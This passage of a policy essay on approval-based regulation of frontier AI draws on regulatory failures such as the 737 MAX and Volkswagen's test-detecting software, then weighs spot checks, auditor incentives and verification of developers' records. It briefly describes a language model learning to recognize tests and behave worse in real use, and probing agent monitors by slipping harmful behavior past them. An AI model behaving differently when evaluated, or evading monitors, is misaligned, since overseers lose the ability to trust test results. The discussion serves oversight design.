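But far more devices take the 510(k) route. In a 2009 review of device approvals, congressional auditors counted about 12,000 clearances under 510(k) in fiscal years 2003 to 2007, and about 170 original premarket approvals. Dividing the recalls by these numbers gives about 7 serious recalls per 1,000 clearances and about 120 per 1,000 approvals. The calculation is crude, because the years don't match and some of the recalled devices were much older. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin and colleagues, 2021) avoided that problem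 by following devices that entered the market between 2008 and 2017. Makers recalled about 11% of the 510(k) devices and 27% of those with premarket approval.

Different kinds of devices go through the two routes, so these results don't mean that clinical evidence makes devices more dangerous. The FDA reserves premarket approval for devices such as heart valves and implanted defibrillators, where a small fault can kill, while many 510(k) devices could do little harm. Manufacturers and the FDA also watch the riskier devices more closely after release, so they find more faults. Measuring the effect of the evidence would require sending similar devices through both routes.

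DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold its metal-on-metal ASR XL hip implant in the United States from 2005 after clearance through 510(k), without a clinical trial. It recalled the implant worldwide in 2010, after British registry data showed that surgeons had to replace about one in eight within five years. A related implant for resurfacing the hip joint used the same metal cup but needed premarket approval in the United States, and it never reached the American market. This is only one example, but in this case the demand for clinical evidence kept a bad design away from some patients.

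In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which the FDA had asked for advice, recommended replacing the 510(k) process because showing that a device is similar to an earlier one doesn't establish that it is safe and effective. The FDA kept the process, but in 2016 it required premarket approval for metal-on-metal hip implants.

AI developers could make the same kind of argument if a gate allowed it. A new model usually resembles the last one in its architecture and most of its training, so its developer could claim that the old test results still apply. The argument would be weakest for dangerous abilities, which matter most, because a new model can acquire one that its predecessor lacked. After a series of models, each "substantially equivalent" to the one before, the newest could also be very different from the last one that the regulator examined properly.

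### The Boeing 737 MAX: when the company checks for the regulator

Aircraft certification is the model for Salvador's AI gate. *Certified Safe* calls the FAA's process remarkably successful because American commercial aviation had seen only two deaths since 2010 while operating over ten million flights a year. That count dates from 2024, before a collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, though the collision wasn't a failure of aircraft certification. More importantly, the count covers only American aviation, so it leaves out two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX.

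Under delegated certification, the FAA authorizes a manufacturer's employees to decide on the agency's behalf whether parts of a new airliner's design meet the rules. The FAA relies on them because they know the aircraft far better than an outsider could, but Boeing selects and pays the ones who do this work on its aircraft. The FAA eventually delegated most of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing.

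In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had first described MCAS to the FAA as having a small effect in rare, high-speed conditions. It then extended the system to lower speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn didn't know about the extension and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

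Boeing had a large financial reason to keep pilot training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about MCAS. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. Prosecutors charged one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

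Boeing also withheld a test result from the FAA. The House transportation committee described it in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, its September 2020 final report on the crashes. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee also found several occasions on which Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA failed to alert it to possible safety problems. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

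The FAA made mistakes too. In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8* (2021), the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Information that reached one part of the FAA didn't always reach the others. The agency also lacked adequate guidance on adding new technology to an old aircraft design, and it hadn't focused its oversight of Boeing on the greatest risks.

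The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, gave the agency a say over which of their employees may act on its behalf, and made it illegal to interfere with those employees. The FAA also took back the final inspection of each new 737 MAX, then returned part of that work to Boeing in 2025. Even after 346 deaths, Congress and the FAA kept delegating work to manufacturers' employees and tried to supervise it better. An AI regulator would face the same shortage of experts and might be tempted to rely on a developer's own safety staff. Those staff know the model best, but they also hold shares in the company.

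### Volkswagen: accurate results from an unrepresentative test

Before Volkswagen could sell a new car in the United States, it needed the EPA's certificate that the car met emission limits. Car makers ran most of the tests themselves, on rollers in a laboratory, following a published driving cycle. The EPA repeated some of them in its own laboratory. This gate was considerably stricter than the ones for chemicals, and it reached step 4 on the five-step scale, because the EPA saw some of the results for itself.

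Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the laboratory tests because their software ran the full emission controls only when it detected a test. It detected tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel and the pattern of speeds. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen sold about half a million of these cars in the United States and about 11 million worldwide.

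Engineers discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions by testing cars on the road for an unrelated purpose. Repeating the same laboratory tests would have produced more passes. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on ordinary American roads, partly because it hoped to show Europeans that clean diesel was possible. The engineers fitted portable instruments to three cars. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35, and another by a factor of 5 to 20, yet both passed in the laboratory of California's air regulator.

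Volkswagen spent more than a year offering technical excuses, and it recalled cars for a software change that didn't fix the problem. A proper explanation came only after the EPA and the Californian regulator said they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without one. In August 2015 an employee told the Californian regulator about the software that cheated emissions tests, and the company formally admitted it in September.

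The scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion in fines, compensation and repairs. That is more than most AI laws could impose, but the risk of such a penalty didn't prevent the fraud, presumably because those responsible thought they were unlikely to be caught. The EPA began testing cars in ways it doesn't announce in advance. The EU added road tests to its approval process from 2017 and later gave the European Commission the power to check cars already on sale and fine their makers.

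### Missing tests, poor records and deceit

The five cases failed in different ways, and most of them failed in more than one.

| Case | Missing tests | Poor records | Deceit |
|---|---|---|---|
| European chemicals | Waivers and substitute data in place of many standard tests | The main failure | None shown, but reviewers weren't looking for forgery |
| American new chemicals | The main failure, and legal | Estimates of use and production went out of date | Hardly needed |
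| Devices under 510(k) | Often no clinical trial, also legal | Weak claims of similarity | Not the main problem |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Too little testing of how ordinary pilots would react | The FAA's picture of MCAS was incomplete and out of date | Boeing admitted deceiving training officials |
| Volkswagen | No road tests for approval | Laboratory results were accurate but misleading | The main failure |

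Companies seem to have lied where the regulator demanded something expensive. American chemical companies could legally leave the toxicity section empty, so they had no reason to invent results. European companies needed some entry for each topic but could often use a cheap one. Meeting the requirements would have meant expensive simulator training for Boeing, and worse fuel economy or expensive equipment for Volkswagen. This fits the earlier worked example, in which the developer had a reason to lie only when the gate demanded specific, expensive tests. Five cases can't establish that pattern, and some chemical companies may have forged results without being caught, since forgery in a dossier is harder to notice than Boeing's two plane crashes.

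The American chemicals case applies most directly to AI as a warning about what to require. A law that required frontier developers to submit "any safety tests conducted" would repeat the 1976 law almost exactly. The result might be less bad for AI, because leading developers already run and publish tests that nobody demands. A test costing a few hundred thousand dollars could also deter the maker of a chemical with a small market, but it is trivial beside the cost of a frontier model. AI developers would be most likely to skip slow tests, such as trials of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, because these could delay a release.

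The poor records under REACH are less relevant to frontier AI in one respect. ECHA had tens of thousands of dossiers and could read only a small share, while a regulator of frontier AI could read everything the few developers filed. But reading everything might not settle much. Chemistry has had standard test guidelines for decades, yet trained German reviewers still couldn't reach a verdict on 31% of entries in one study and 42% of dossiers in the other. AI testing has far fewer agreed standards, so an AI regulator would probably leave more questions unresolved. It also couldn't wait two or three years for a missing study, because the developer would have replaced the model by then.

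Boeing's concealment is also a good comparison for AI. An AI developer can change a model late in its development, as Boeing changed MCAS, and the people who assess its dangers may keep working from an old description. A regulator can address this fairly easily by requiring a new filing whenever the developer changes the model in a listed way, and by making one official responsible for reviewing the model as a whole. This still depends on the developer reporting the change. Bommasani and colleagues drew their "trust but verify" approach partly from consumer products and energy, and Boeing's case also supports it.

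The problem at Volkswagen may arise in AI even when nobody intends to cheat. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognized a test, whereas a language model can learn to recognize one during training without its developer wanting it to. The developer could then file accurate test results in good faith for a model that behaves worse in use. Penalties for fraud and protection for whistleblowers would not help, because nobody at the company would know the results were misleading. The West Virginia engineers found Volkswagen's problem by measuring cars in ordinary traffic. The equivalent for AI is to study how a model behaves with real users, which is hardest to do before its release.

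## How much checking keeps reports honest?

Each company in the industry cases faced one level of checking, so nobody can tell how it would have behaved under another. Finding out requires choosing at random which firms or people to check more closely, as researchers have done with factories in western India and taxpayers in Denmark.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant picks and pays its own auditor. The auditor is supposed to visit in three seasons, measure what leaves the boiler stack and wastewater outlet, and send a report to the state pollution board. On paper, the board can disqualify an auditor who files inaccurate reports, and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

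Judging by their prices, many auditors probably weren't doing proper audits. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant. The board thought the reports too unreliable to act on and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half at random and put them under new rules for two years:

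- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, and nothing from the plant.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

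The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of those plants, which showed how honestly their auditors had been reporting.

Auditors hired by the plants falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings across all pollutants. For airborne particles, they reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while repeat measurements found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' particle readings (73%) fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements.

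The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5 in 100. Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants where it was assigned and checked. So the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

The plants also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations below those of the comparison plants, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few very dirty comparison plants account for much of this difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

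But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because the board punished few others severely. When its own inspectors found a plant at up to one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Plants changed their behavior in response to honest reports only where the regulator was likely to act on them. An AI regulator that checks records carefully but never refuses to approve a model would therefore probably get accurate records but little extra safety.

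The experiment doesn't show that 20% is the right amount of checking. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't separate the effect of the repeats from that of random assignment or better pay. Reported pollution did jump at the start of the second year, just when pay for accuracy began, which is some evidence that this pay helped on its own. They also expect the parts to depend on each other. An auditor whom nobody rechecks can take a higher fee without reporting more accurately, and one who needs the plant's business next year still gains from being lenient.

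Two years may also be too short to see how people adapt. For example, the colleges could eventually start colluding with the auditors they check. The cost was modest, at about $1,300 per plant. Duflo and colleagues put the benefits at $7,300, but they describe these numbers as far from definitive.

About three in ten plants filed no audit in a typical year, and the new rules did not clearly change that share. A gate at deployment would at least solve this problem, because a developer that files nothing can't release its model.

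### Taxpayers in Denmark

People can also report honestly because someone else has already given the authorities the same information. Danish employers report wages directly to the tax office, so an employee who understates them will almost certainly be caught, whereas nobody else reports what a plumber earns from cash jobs.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied both self-reported income and income reported by third parties, such as employers, in a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authorities thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The following year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

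The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* estimates that Danes evaded tax on 0.3% of income reported by third parties and 37% of self-reported income. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so overall evasion was only about 2%. The 37% figure is probably an underestimate, because even a thorough audit misses some well-hidden income.

Third-party reporting wasn't randomly assigned, so some of the difference could reflect the kinds of people who earn each type of income. But the gap is very large. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010) concludes that low evasion in rich countries owes more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat. That gives reason to doubt that people's dislike of lying will make a weak gate work. Danes with unverified income still declared most of it, but a regulator would not be satisfied with safety records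 that left out a third of the unfavorable results.

In the randomized part of the experiment, Kleven and colleagues found that people who had been audited declared more self-reported income the following year. Letters stating a chance of an audit also increased the income people declared, and the effect was larger when the stated chance was higher. A regulator can therefore get some of the benefit of checking just by announcing it, as long as people believe the announcement.

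The Danish results suggest that AI regulators should get facts from someone other than the developer where possible. A cloud company knows how much computation it sold for a training run, and an outside laboratory that ran a test could send the results straight to the regulator. But when a developer owns its data centres and tests its own models, no third party can report these facts the way an employer reports wages.

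### The arithmetic of spot checks

Where the regulator has only the developer's word, it can repeat some of the tests. Suppose a file contains N results, of which f are false, and the regulator repeats m of them at random. The chance that it picks at least one false result is

1 − C(N − f, m) ÷ C(N, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain no false result. With 50 results in the file, the formula gives these chances:

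| False results among the 50 | Regulator repeats 5 | Regulator repeats 10 | Regulator repeats 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 19% | 36% | 64% |
| 5 | 42% | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 69% | 92% | 99.7% |

If the developer invented every result in the file, reliably repeating any one test would expose the fabrication. Spot checks are much weaker against a single false result, because repeating m of the N tests has only an m ÷ N chance of catching it.

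Even so, a few repeats can be enough if the penalty is large. In the earlier worked example, inventing results saved the developer $12.7 million, so a fine of $100 million required about a 12.7% chance of exposure. Repeating seven of the 50 tests gives a 14% chance even if only one result is false. If the developer stood to lose the whole $500 million from deployment, a chance of about 2.5% would keep it honest, and two repeats would be enough.

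Hiding one bad result can be worth much more than that. Suppose a model has failed one of the 50 tests. A proper fix would cost the developer 150, mostly from delay, while releasing the model as it is would cost an expected 100. Hiding the failure therefore saves 50 unless the regulator catches it, in which case the developer pays the fine and still has to make the fix. With a fine of 100, the developer stays honest only if the chance of being caught exceeds one in three, which means the regulator must repeat 17 of the 50 tests. With a fine of 500, repeating five is enough.

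A purely random sample is therefore a poor choice when some results matter far more than others. With enough staff to repeat ten tests, a regulator could always repeat the five most likely to decide approval and choose the other five at random from the remaining 45. It would then recheck every decisive result, and any other result would have an 11% chance of being rechecked. The regulator should choose the random tests only after the developer has filed its report, or the developer will know which results it can safely invent.

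Hiding results in more filings also raises the chance of being caught at least once. A developer that hides one result in each of four filings, with ten repeats each time, has a 59% chance.

All these figures hold only if repeating a test settles whether the original result was true. AI test results vary from run to run, so a repeat of a false result may agree with it by chance. If a repeat exposes a false result only 60% of the time, the chance of catching a lone false result with ten repeats falls from 20% to 12%, just below the level needed with a fine of 100 in the worked example. With five false results, the chance of catching at least one falls from 69% to 48%.

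Noise can also make an honest developer look dishonest. If 5% of true results fail to match when repeated, ten repeats of an honest file will produce at least one mismatch 40% of the time, so a regulator that fined every mismatch would often punish honest developers. If it instead repeated each mismatched test once more and acted only when the second attempt also disagreed, false alarms would fall to about 2.5% of honest files, but the chance of catching a single lie would also fall, from 12% to about 7%. Reducing both kinds of error requires running each repeat more times or making the test more consistent, and both cost money.

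In Gujarat the researchers faced a similar problem, because pollution varies from day to day. They averaged the differences over nine pollutants and paid auditors according to that average, rather than accusing an auditor over one bad match. An AI regulator could also look for a pattern across a developer's results, such as repeat tests that come out worse far more often than better.

### A smaller penalty for owning up

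A developer may discover after filing that one of its results is wrong, perhaps because the scoring program had a bug. If admitting the error brings the full penalty, the developer has a reason to keep quiet and hope no one notices.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how to encourage violators to report themselves without making violations more attractive. It proposes fining people who report their own violation about as much as they could expect to pay on average if they stayed silent. With a fine of 100 and a 20% chance of exposure, a violator who stays silent pays 20 on average, and so will prefer to confess if the fine for confessing is 19. Breaking the rule still costs almost as much as before, so nearly everyone the old system deterred remains deterred.

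Confession saves the regulator work because it doesn't have to investigate developers who confess. Suppose ten developers have filed records and four of the records are false. If each developer has a one-in-five chance of being investigated, the regulator does two investigations on average. If the four confess, it can keep the same chance for the other six with an average of only 1.2. Kaplow and Shavell point out that confession also replaces an uncertain penalty with a certain payment, which benefits anyone who dislikes risk.

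The penalty for developers who confess can be set too low. In the worked example, inventing a record saves the developer 12.7, so if the penalty after confessing were only 5, it could invent the record, win approval and confess after the launch. The reduced penalty here has to be between 12.7 and 20. The regulator should also require the missing tests, and perhaps suspend the release until it has seen them. It must stop accepting confessions once it has chosen which results to repeat, or every developer will wait to find out whether its results were chosen before deciding to confess.

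Self-reporting can't replace checking, because people confess only to avoid a worse expected outcome. If nobody ever checks, people who stay silent face no penalty, so a reduced penalty for confessing gives them no reason to confess.

### Who should pay the checker?

A developer that chooses and pays its own tester creates the same conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's audits. Anthropic's draft bill would ban fees that depend on the result, which removes the most obvious incentive to report favorably, but an evaluator would still want the developer to hire it again the next year. In the Gujarat experiment, plants no longer chose their auditors or controlled the fee.

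If developers don't pay their checkers, someone still has to decide what the checkers are paid for. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) argues that paying a bounty for every violation would fail, even though the government would pay only for results. The paper models a "regulatory market", a proposal in which the government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators to check whether AI companies meet them. Each regulator chooses whether to be careful, which costs it 1, or careless, which costs nothing. A careful regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a careless one never does. Companies can see which kind they face before they decide how safe to be.

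Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay. Under the bounty, a regulator earns 1.2 for catching an unsafe company. Under what they call vigilant incentives, every regulator receives 1.2 but has to give it back if it let an unsafe company through. Putting these numbers into their formulas gives the regulator's average profit:

| How AI companies behave | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, careless regulator | Vigilant pay, careful regulator | Vigilant pay, careless regulator |
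|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most because it describes companies that careful checking can deter. When a careful regulator works for bounties, these companies behave safely, so it catches nobody and earns no bounties, but it still has to pay for its tools and staff. It does better by becoming careless, and then the companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty doesn't help, since there are still no violations to catch. Vigilant pay instead rewards the careful regulator for the violations it prevented.

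Vigilant pay has weaknesses too. Once companies are safe out of habit, a careless regulator earns more than a careful one (first row), so regulators check less carefully until some company takes advantage. When Bova and colleagues simulate regulators and companies that copy their most successful peers, careful regulators become common but never universal. If companies are unsafe whatever happens (second row), careful checking doesn't pay under either scheme.

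Bova and colleagues also compare private regulators with a government agency that always checks carefully. The agency deters more unsafe conduct, but it also slows companies when the danger is small and society would prefer speed. Bova and colleagues therefore favour the private market. However, they find that slowing companies too much is no longer an important worry once enough of the harm falls on outsiders. Although they don't say so, this seems to weaken their case against the agency in the situation an approval gate is meant for.

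The model's most demanding assumption is that the government always finds out when a private regulator has missed something. If it discovers only some of the misses, a careless regulator often keeps its fee. Extending the calculation in the last row shows that careful checking pays only if the fee times the share of misses discovered is more than 1. A fee of 1.2 is enough if the government discovers over 83% of the misses, but the fee has to exceed 5 if it discovers 20%. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need to monitor AI companies itself, so private regulators can reduce that work but can't take it over.

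The Gujarat experiment paid auditors for accuracy, which is much closer to vigilant pay than to a bounty, though it didn't test this model. An auditor earned as much for correctly reporting a clean plant as for correctly reporting a dirty one. Paying this way also protects the firm being checked, because a tester on a bounty has a reason to exaggerate or invent dangers.

The people who check developers' reports need checking too. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) assigns part of this job to journalists and other commentators, who can investigate either developers or regulators. But good investigations cost money, and commentators in the model can save effort by publishing a recommendation they haven't researched. Adding another layer of checkers helps only if they have a reason to be careful.

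### What changes with a few very large developers

Gujarat's pollution board regulates about 20,000 plants, while an AI regulator would have only a handful of developers to watch, which makes parts of the Indian reform harder to copy. In the second year, 27 audit firms worked under the new rules, enough to assign at random and rank by accuracy. If only three or four organizations can test a frontier model properly, ranking them means little and each developer can guess which one will test its model. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an AI tester would. But longer assignments also give the tester and developer more time to become friendly.

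An AI tester may also depend far more on a single client than a Gujarat audit team did. Each team could serve up to 15 plants, so it could bear losing one. A testing organization that displeases a leading developer might lose much of its income, as well as access to the models it needs for its work. One advantage of a market with few auditors is that each has a valuable reputation to protect, but Duflo and colleagues think recent American financial history shows that reputation isn't enough without oversight.

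The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same outlets and with the same methods. But two honest laboratories testing the same AI model might give it different tools or instructions and get quite different scores. Until testers agree on methods, regulators will often be unable to tell a false report from an honest disagreement.

A small textile plant also has little power over its regulator. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off water or electricity at about one plant in ten. A government may hesitate to impose a comparable penalty on a developer that is worth hundreds of billions of dollars and whose models are used by the government's own agencies. If developers expect the government to back down, the penalty they expect is close to zero, and no amount of spot-checking will make honest reporting in their interest.

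Large developers can also influence how well they are checked. Bova and colleagues model 50 companies and 50 regulators that learn mainly by imitation, but they acknowledge that the biggest AI companies may plan further ahead. Such a company could behave well while the government is deciding how much checking to fund, then take more risks once the budget has shrunk. It could also hire the regulator's best staff. The model leaves out this kind of influence, and Danish taxpayers had no way to exert it.

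Finally, frontier AI regulators can tolerate fewer false reports than Gujarat's pollution regulator could. About 5 in every 100 readings in Gujarat were still false after the reform, but the public gained because total pollution fell. With frontier AI, one false result about whether a model can help someone work with a pathogen could matter more than all the other results combined. A random check on a fifth of the results would miss it four times in five, so a regulator should repeat the pathogen test for every model.

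## What can a regulator check about an AI model?

To repeat a developer's pathogen test, a regulator has to get hold of the model, know which version it has, and run the test as the developer did. Drug regulators seldom have trouble with the equivalent steps for a drug. According to Carpenter and Ezell, drug approval is workable because a drug is a clearly defined product with measurable risks, the regulator can see what the company does with it, and the authorities can usually stop unapproved sales. Frontier AI meets these conditions less well, although they think better tests and experience with lighter rules could narrow the gap.

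### Are models enough like drugs?

A drug stays the same molecule from the first trial to the pharmacy, so reports from thousands of patients can count as evidence about one product. An AI model changes much more easily, for instance when its developer fine-tunes it (trains it a little further) or a customer gives it new tools. Carpenter and Ezell point out that such changes can alter the risks, so a regulator needs a rule for deciding when a changed model is a new product. The regulator also can't assume that an incident with one version is good evidence about another.

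The law can solve part of this problem. American drug law helped define what it regulates, with categories such as the "new molecular entity", and an AI law could list the changes that require fresh approval. *Certified Safe* suggests a lighter rule for safety fixes after release, under which the developer notifies the regulator and the model stays in use during a new round of sample tests. Neither rule would help much with a model whose weights the developer has published, because anyone can change it. Companies that build products on another developer's model are also a problem, because their choices affect the risk but they often lack the expertise and inside information to test for it.

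Some regulators can set a numerical limit on risk. For commercial space launches, the FAA requires that the expected number of casualties from debris, toxic gas and blast be no more than 0.0001, or one per 10,000 launches. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model. Salvador thinks a regulator might not need one if it required developers to make the risk as low as is reasonably practicable once it is below a clearly unacceptable level. But deciding whether a model is below that level seems to require at least a rough estimate of its risk.

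Testers can look for dangers they can imagine. In red teaming, for example, they attack a model to find its weaknesses. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to stress tests in finance, which check whether an institution would survive a crisis. Stress tests before 2008 didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

A drug company's conduct is also easier to observe. In the United States, it needs the FDA's permission to study a new drug in people, and hospitals, funders and outside statisticians often know about the trial too. Even so, companies don't always run the studies they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to further studies five years later. Regulators supervise banks much more closely. American agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and regulators see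 hundreds of figures on each large bank every quarter.

An AI regulator could manage with far fewer people, but it would still need regular data from developers. Unlike drug trials, AI tests run on computers, so software can record every run automatically. The law could require developers to keep the logs.

Bans on unapproved drugs work partly because insurers generally won't pay for such drugs. An unapproved chatbot on sale to the public would be about as hard to hide as an unapproved drug in a pharmacy. A model used only inside the company that developed it, or run on servers in another country, is much easier to hide. Carpenter and Ezell therefore expect shared international rules to matter more for AI than for drugs.

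Some regard enforcement and the lack of established warning signs for catastrophic risk as the greatest obstacles to approval regulation. The lack of warning signs seems harder to fix, because a government can require access to a model by law but can't create a science of AI risk that way. In the US, a 1906 law let the federal government remove drugs from the market but not require approval first, and drug regulators could then learn from experience. AI regulators may not get that chance if the first serious accident is a catastrophe.

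### What tools would the regulator have?

Salvador gives his imagined regulator five ways to check a developer's claims:

- Officials can observe a test, from its design to the final run.
- They can repeat a sample of the developer's tests, without saying in advance which ones.
- They can build up a private collection of tests.
- They can have full access to the model, including its weights, and so run any experiment that the developer can.
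- They can inspect laboratories and data centres.

An official who observes a test can confirm that it took place as the developer described, but can't tell whether the developer had already run it 20 times the week before. Repeating a test checks the result, and repeating even a small sample of tests can deter developers from lying if the penalty is large enough. Neither method helps if the test is too easy, which is one reason for the regulator to have its own tests.

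Full access lets the regulator look for abilities that the developer missed or did not want to find. Salvador says testers should use whatever methods the model's future users will have. For example, if users will be able to fine-tune the model, testers should fine-tune it too.

Inspectors can check things outside the model, such as locks, staff accounts and servers, but only if officials use their powers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can request an inspection of any facility in another member state at short notice. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no country has ever done so.

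### Checking the record part by part

Salvador calls an obstacle to his scheme shallow if it is solvable, deep if it could defeat the scheme unless much more work is done, and blurry if it could turn out either way. The table lists his ratings alongside the evidence and access that each part of a developer's record would require.

| Part of the record | Evidence that could confirm it | Access the regulator needs | Salvador's rating of the enforcement problem |
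|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used | Chip counts, running times, logs of the training run | Data centres and cloud companies' records | Solvable |
| Test results | Observed and repeated tests, complete logs | The model and the full test set-up | Uncertain |
| Safeguards | Attempts to get round them, records of past alarms | The model with and without safeguards, internal systems | Uncertain |
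| Security | Simulated break-ins, access logs, interviews | Buildings, networks and staff | Uncertain |
| Identity of the deployed model | Fingerprints of the weights, comparison of answers | The approved weights and the servers in use | Severe |

Computing power is the easiest part to check. Few data centres can host a very large training run, and most companies can't afford one. A developer could split a run between two cloud companies to make it look smaller, but Salvador expects rules on identifying customers to make that difficult. He also relied on a federal requirement to report large computing clusters, which came from a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

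A regulator can use chip counts and dates to catch a large lie about training compute, but needs logs of the run itself to settle a close case. Suppose a developer reports a training run of 8 × 10^25 operations, a little below Salvador's threshold of 10^26. Records show that the run used 50,000 chips for 60 days, and that each chip can do at most 10^15 operations a second. Running at top speed throughout, the chips would have done 2.6 × 10^26 operations. The report is true if they averaged 31% of that speed. If they averaged 40%, the run was just over the threshold and the developer should have applied for approval.

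Small experiments are almost impossible to detect. Scher writes about verifying an international halt to AI research, which is much harder than checking an application for approval. He cites an estimate that about half of the new techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips to develop, or about 10^21 operations. Salvador's threshold is 100,000 times higher. A regulator could therefore measure a training run accurately and still know little about the research that made the model more capable than its size suggests.

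To check a test result, the regulator needs the exact version of the model, the questions, the tools the model could use, the scoring program and the results of every run. Carpenter and Ezell warn that developers may not document all their internal tests, so some of this may not exist. Salvador is unsure how serious false results would be, because officials could follow many experiments from start to finish. He thinks certification might still work despite a few false results, especially once the regulator has its own tests. That seems less plausible if a false result comes from a decisive test, such as the one for help with pathogens.

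A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, so even a complete and accurate test record is limited evidence of how it will behave after release.

Anyone with an account can try to bypass the safeguards on a public model. Testers also need a version without safeguards to learn how much harm the safeguards prevent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that some outside evaluators have already tested such versions.

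Other safeguards are invisible to customers. For example, developers use software to monitor their AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. To check this software, an evaluator has to know which activity it covers, try to slip harmful behavior past it, and find out how staff responded to earlier alarms. A safeguard that worked during the review may disappear later if the developer removes some safety training. Salvador also worries that a developer might skip some required tests during training to save money. Inspectors might notice, but he expects skipped tests to become harder to detect as developers combine more safeguards.

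For security, Salvador would certify each data centre according to the strongest attacker it could keep out. He would set similar requirements for every employee account that can reach the model. A regulator could test the security by hiring people to try to break in. A successful break-in would show that the security is inadequate. A failed month-long attempt would be some evidence that it can stop criminals with similar resources, but much weaker evidence that it can stop a foreign intelligence service that can spend years and recruit insiders. Inspectors are also a security risk if they can take the model's weights away with them.

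The regulator's hardest task is to confirm that the developer is using the approved model, and only as the approval allows. A regulator that has the approved weights can compute their digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes, and compare it with the fingerprint of the file on the developer's servers. But the regulator would have to check for itself which file the servers load. An update made in good faith would also change the fingerprint.

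The regulator could instead compare answers from the approved model and the public service. Suppose the approved model refuses one kind of dangerous request 95% of the time and a substitute refuses it 90%. With about 430 requests to each, the regulator would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there were none. If the substitute refused 94% of the time, the same check would take about 8,100 requests to each. The comparison would also miss any difference in behavior that the regulator didn't think to test.

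The FDA requires identifiers on medical devices, and researchers have proposed something similar for AI models. Salvador doubts that this would stop a developer determined to cheat. He is equally worried about secret use inside the company. Right after a training run supervised by the regulator, a developer could copy the model for its own engineers, and no test of the public service would reveal it. He takes some comfort in the fact that a developer must train an unapproved model before using it, and training is hard to hide. But this doesn't help if the unapproved model is a copy, or a lightly altered version, of one that the regulator has already watched the developer train.

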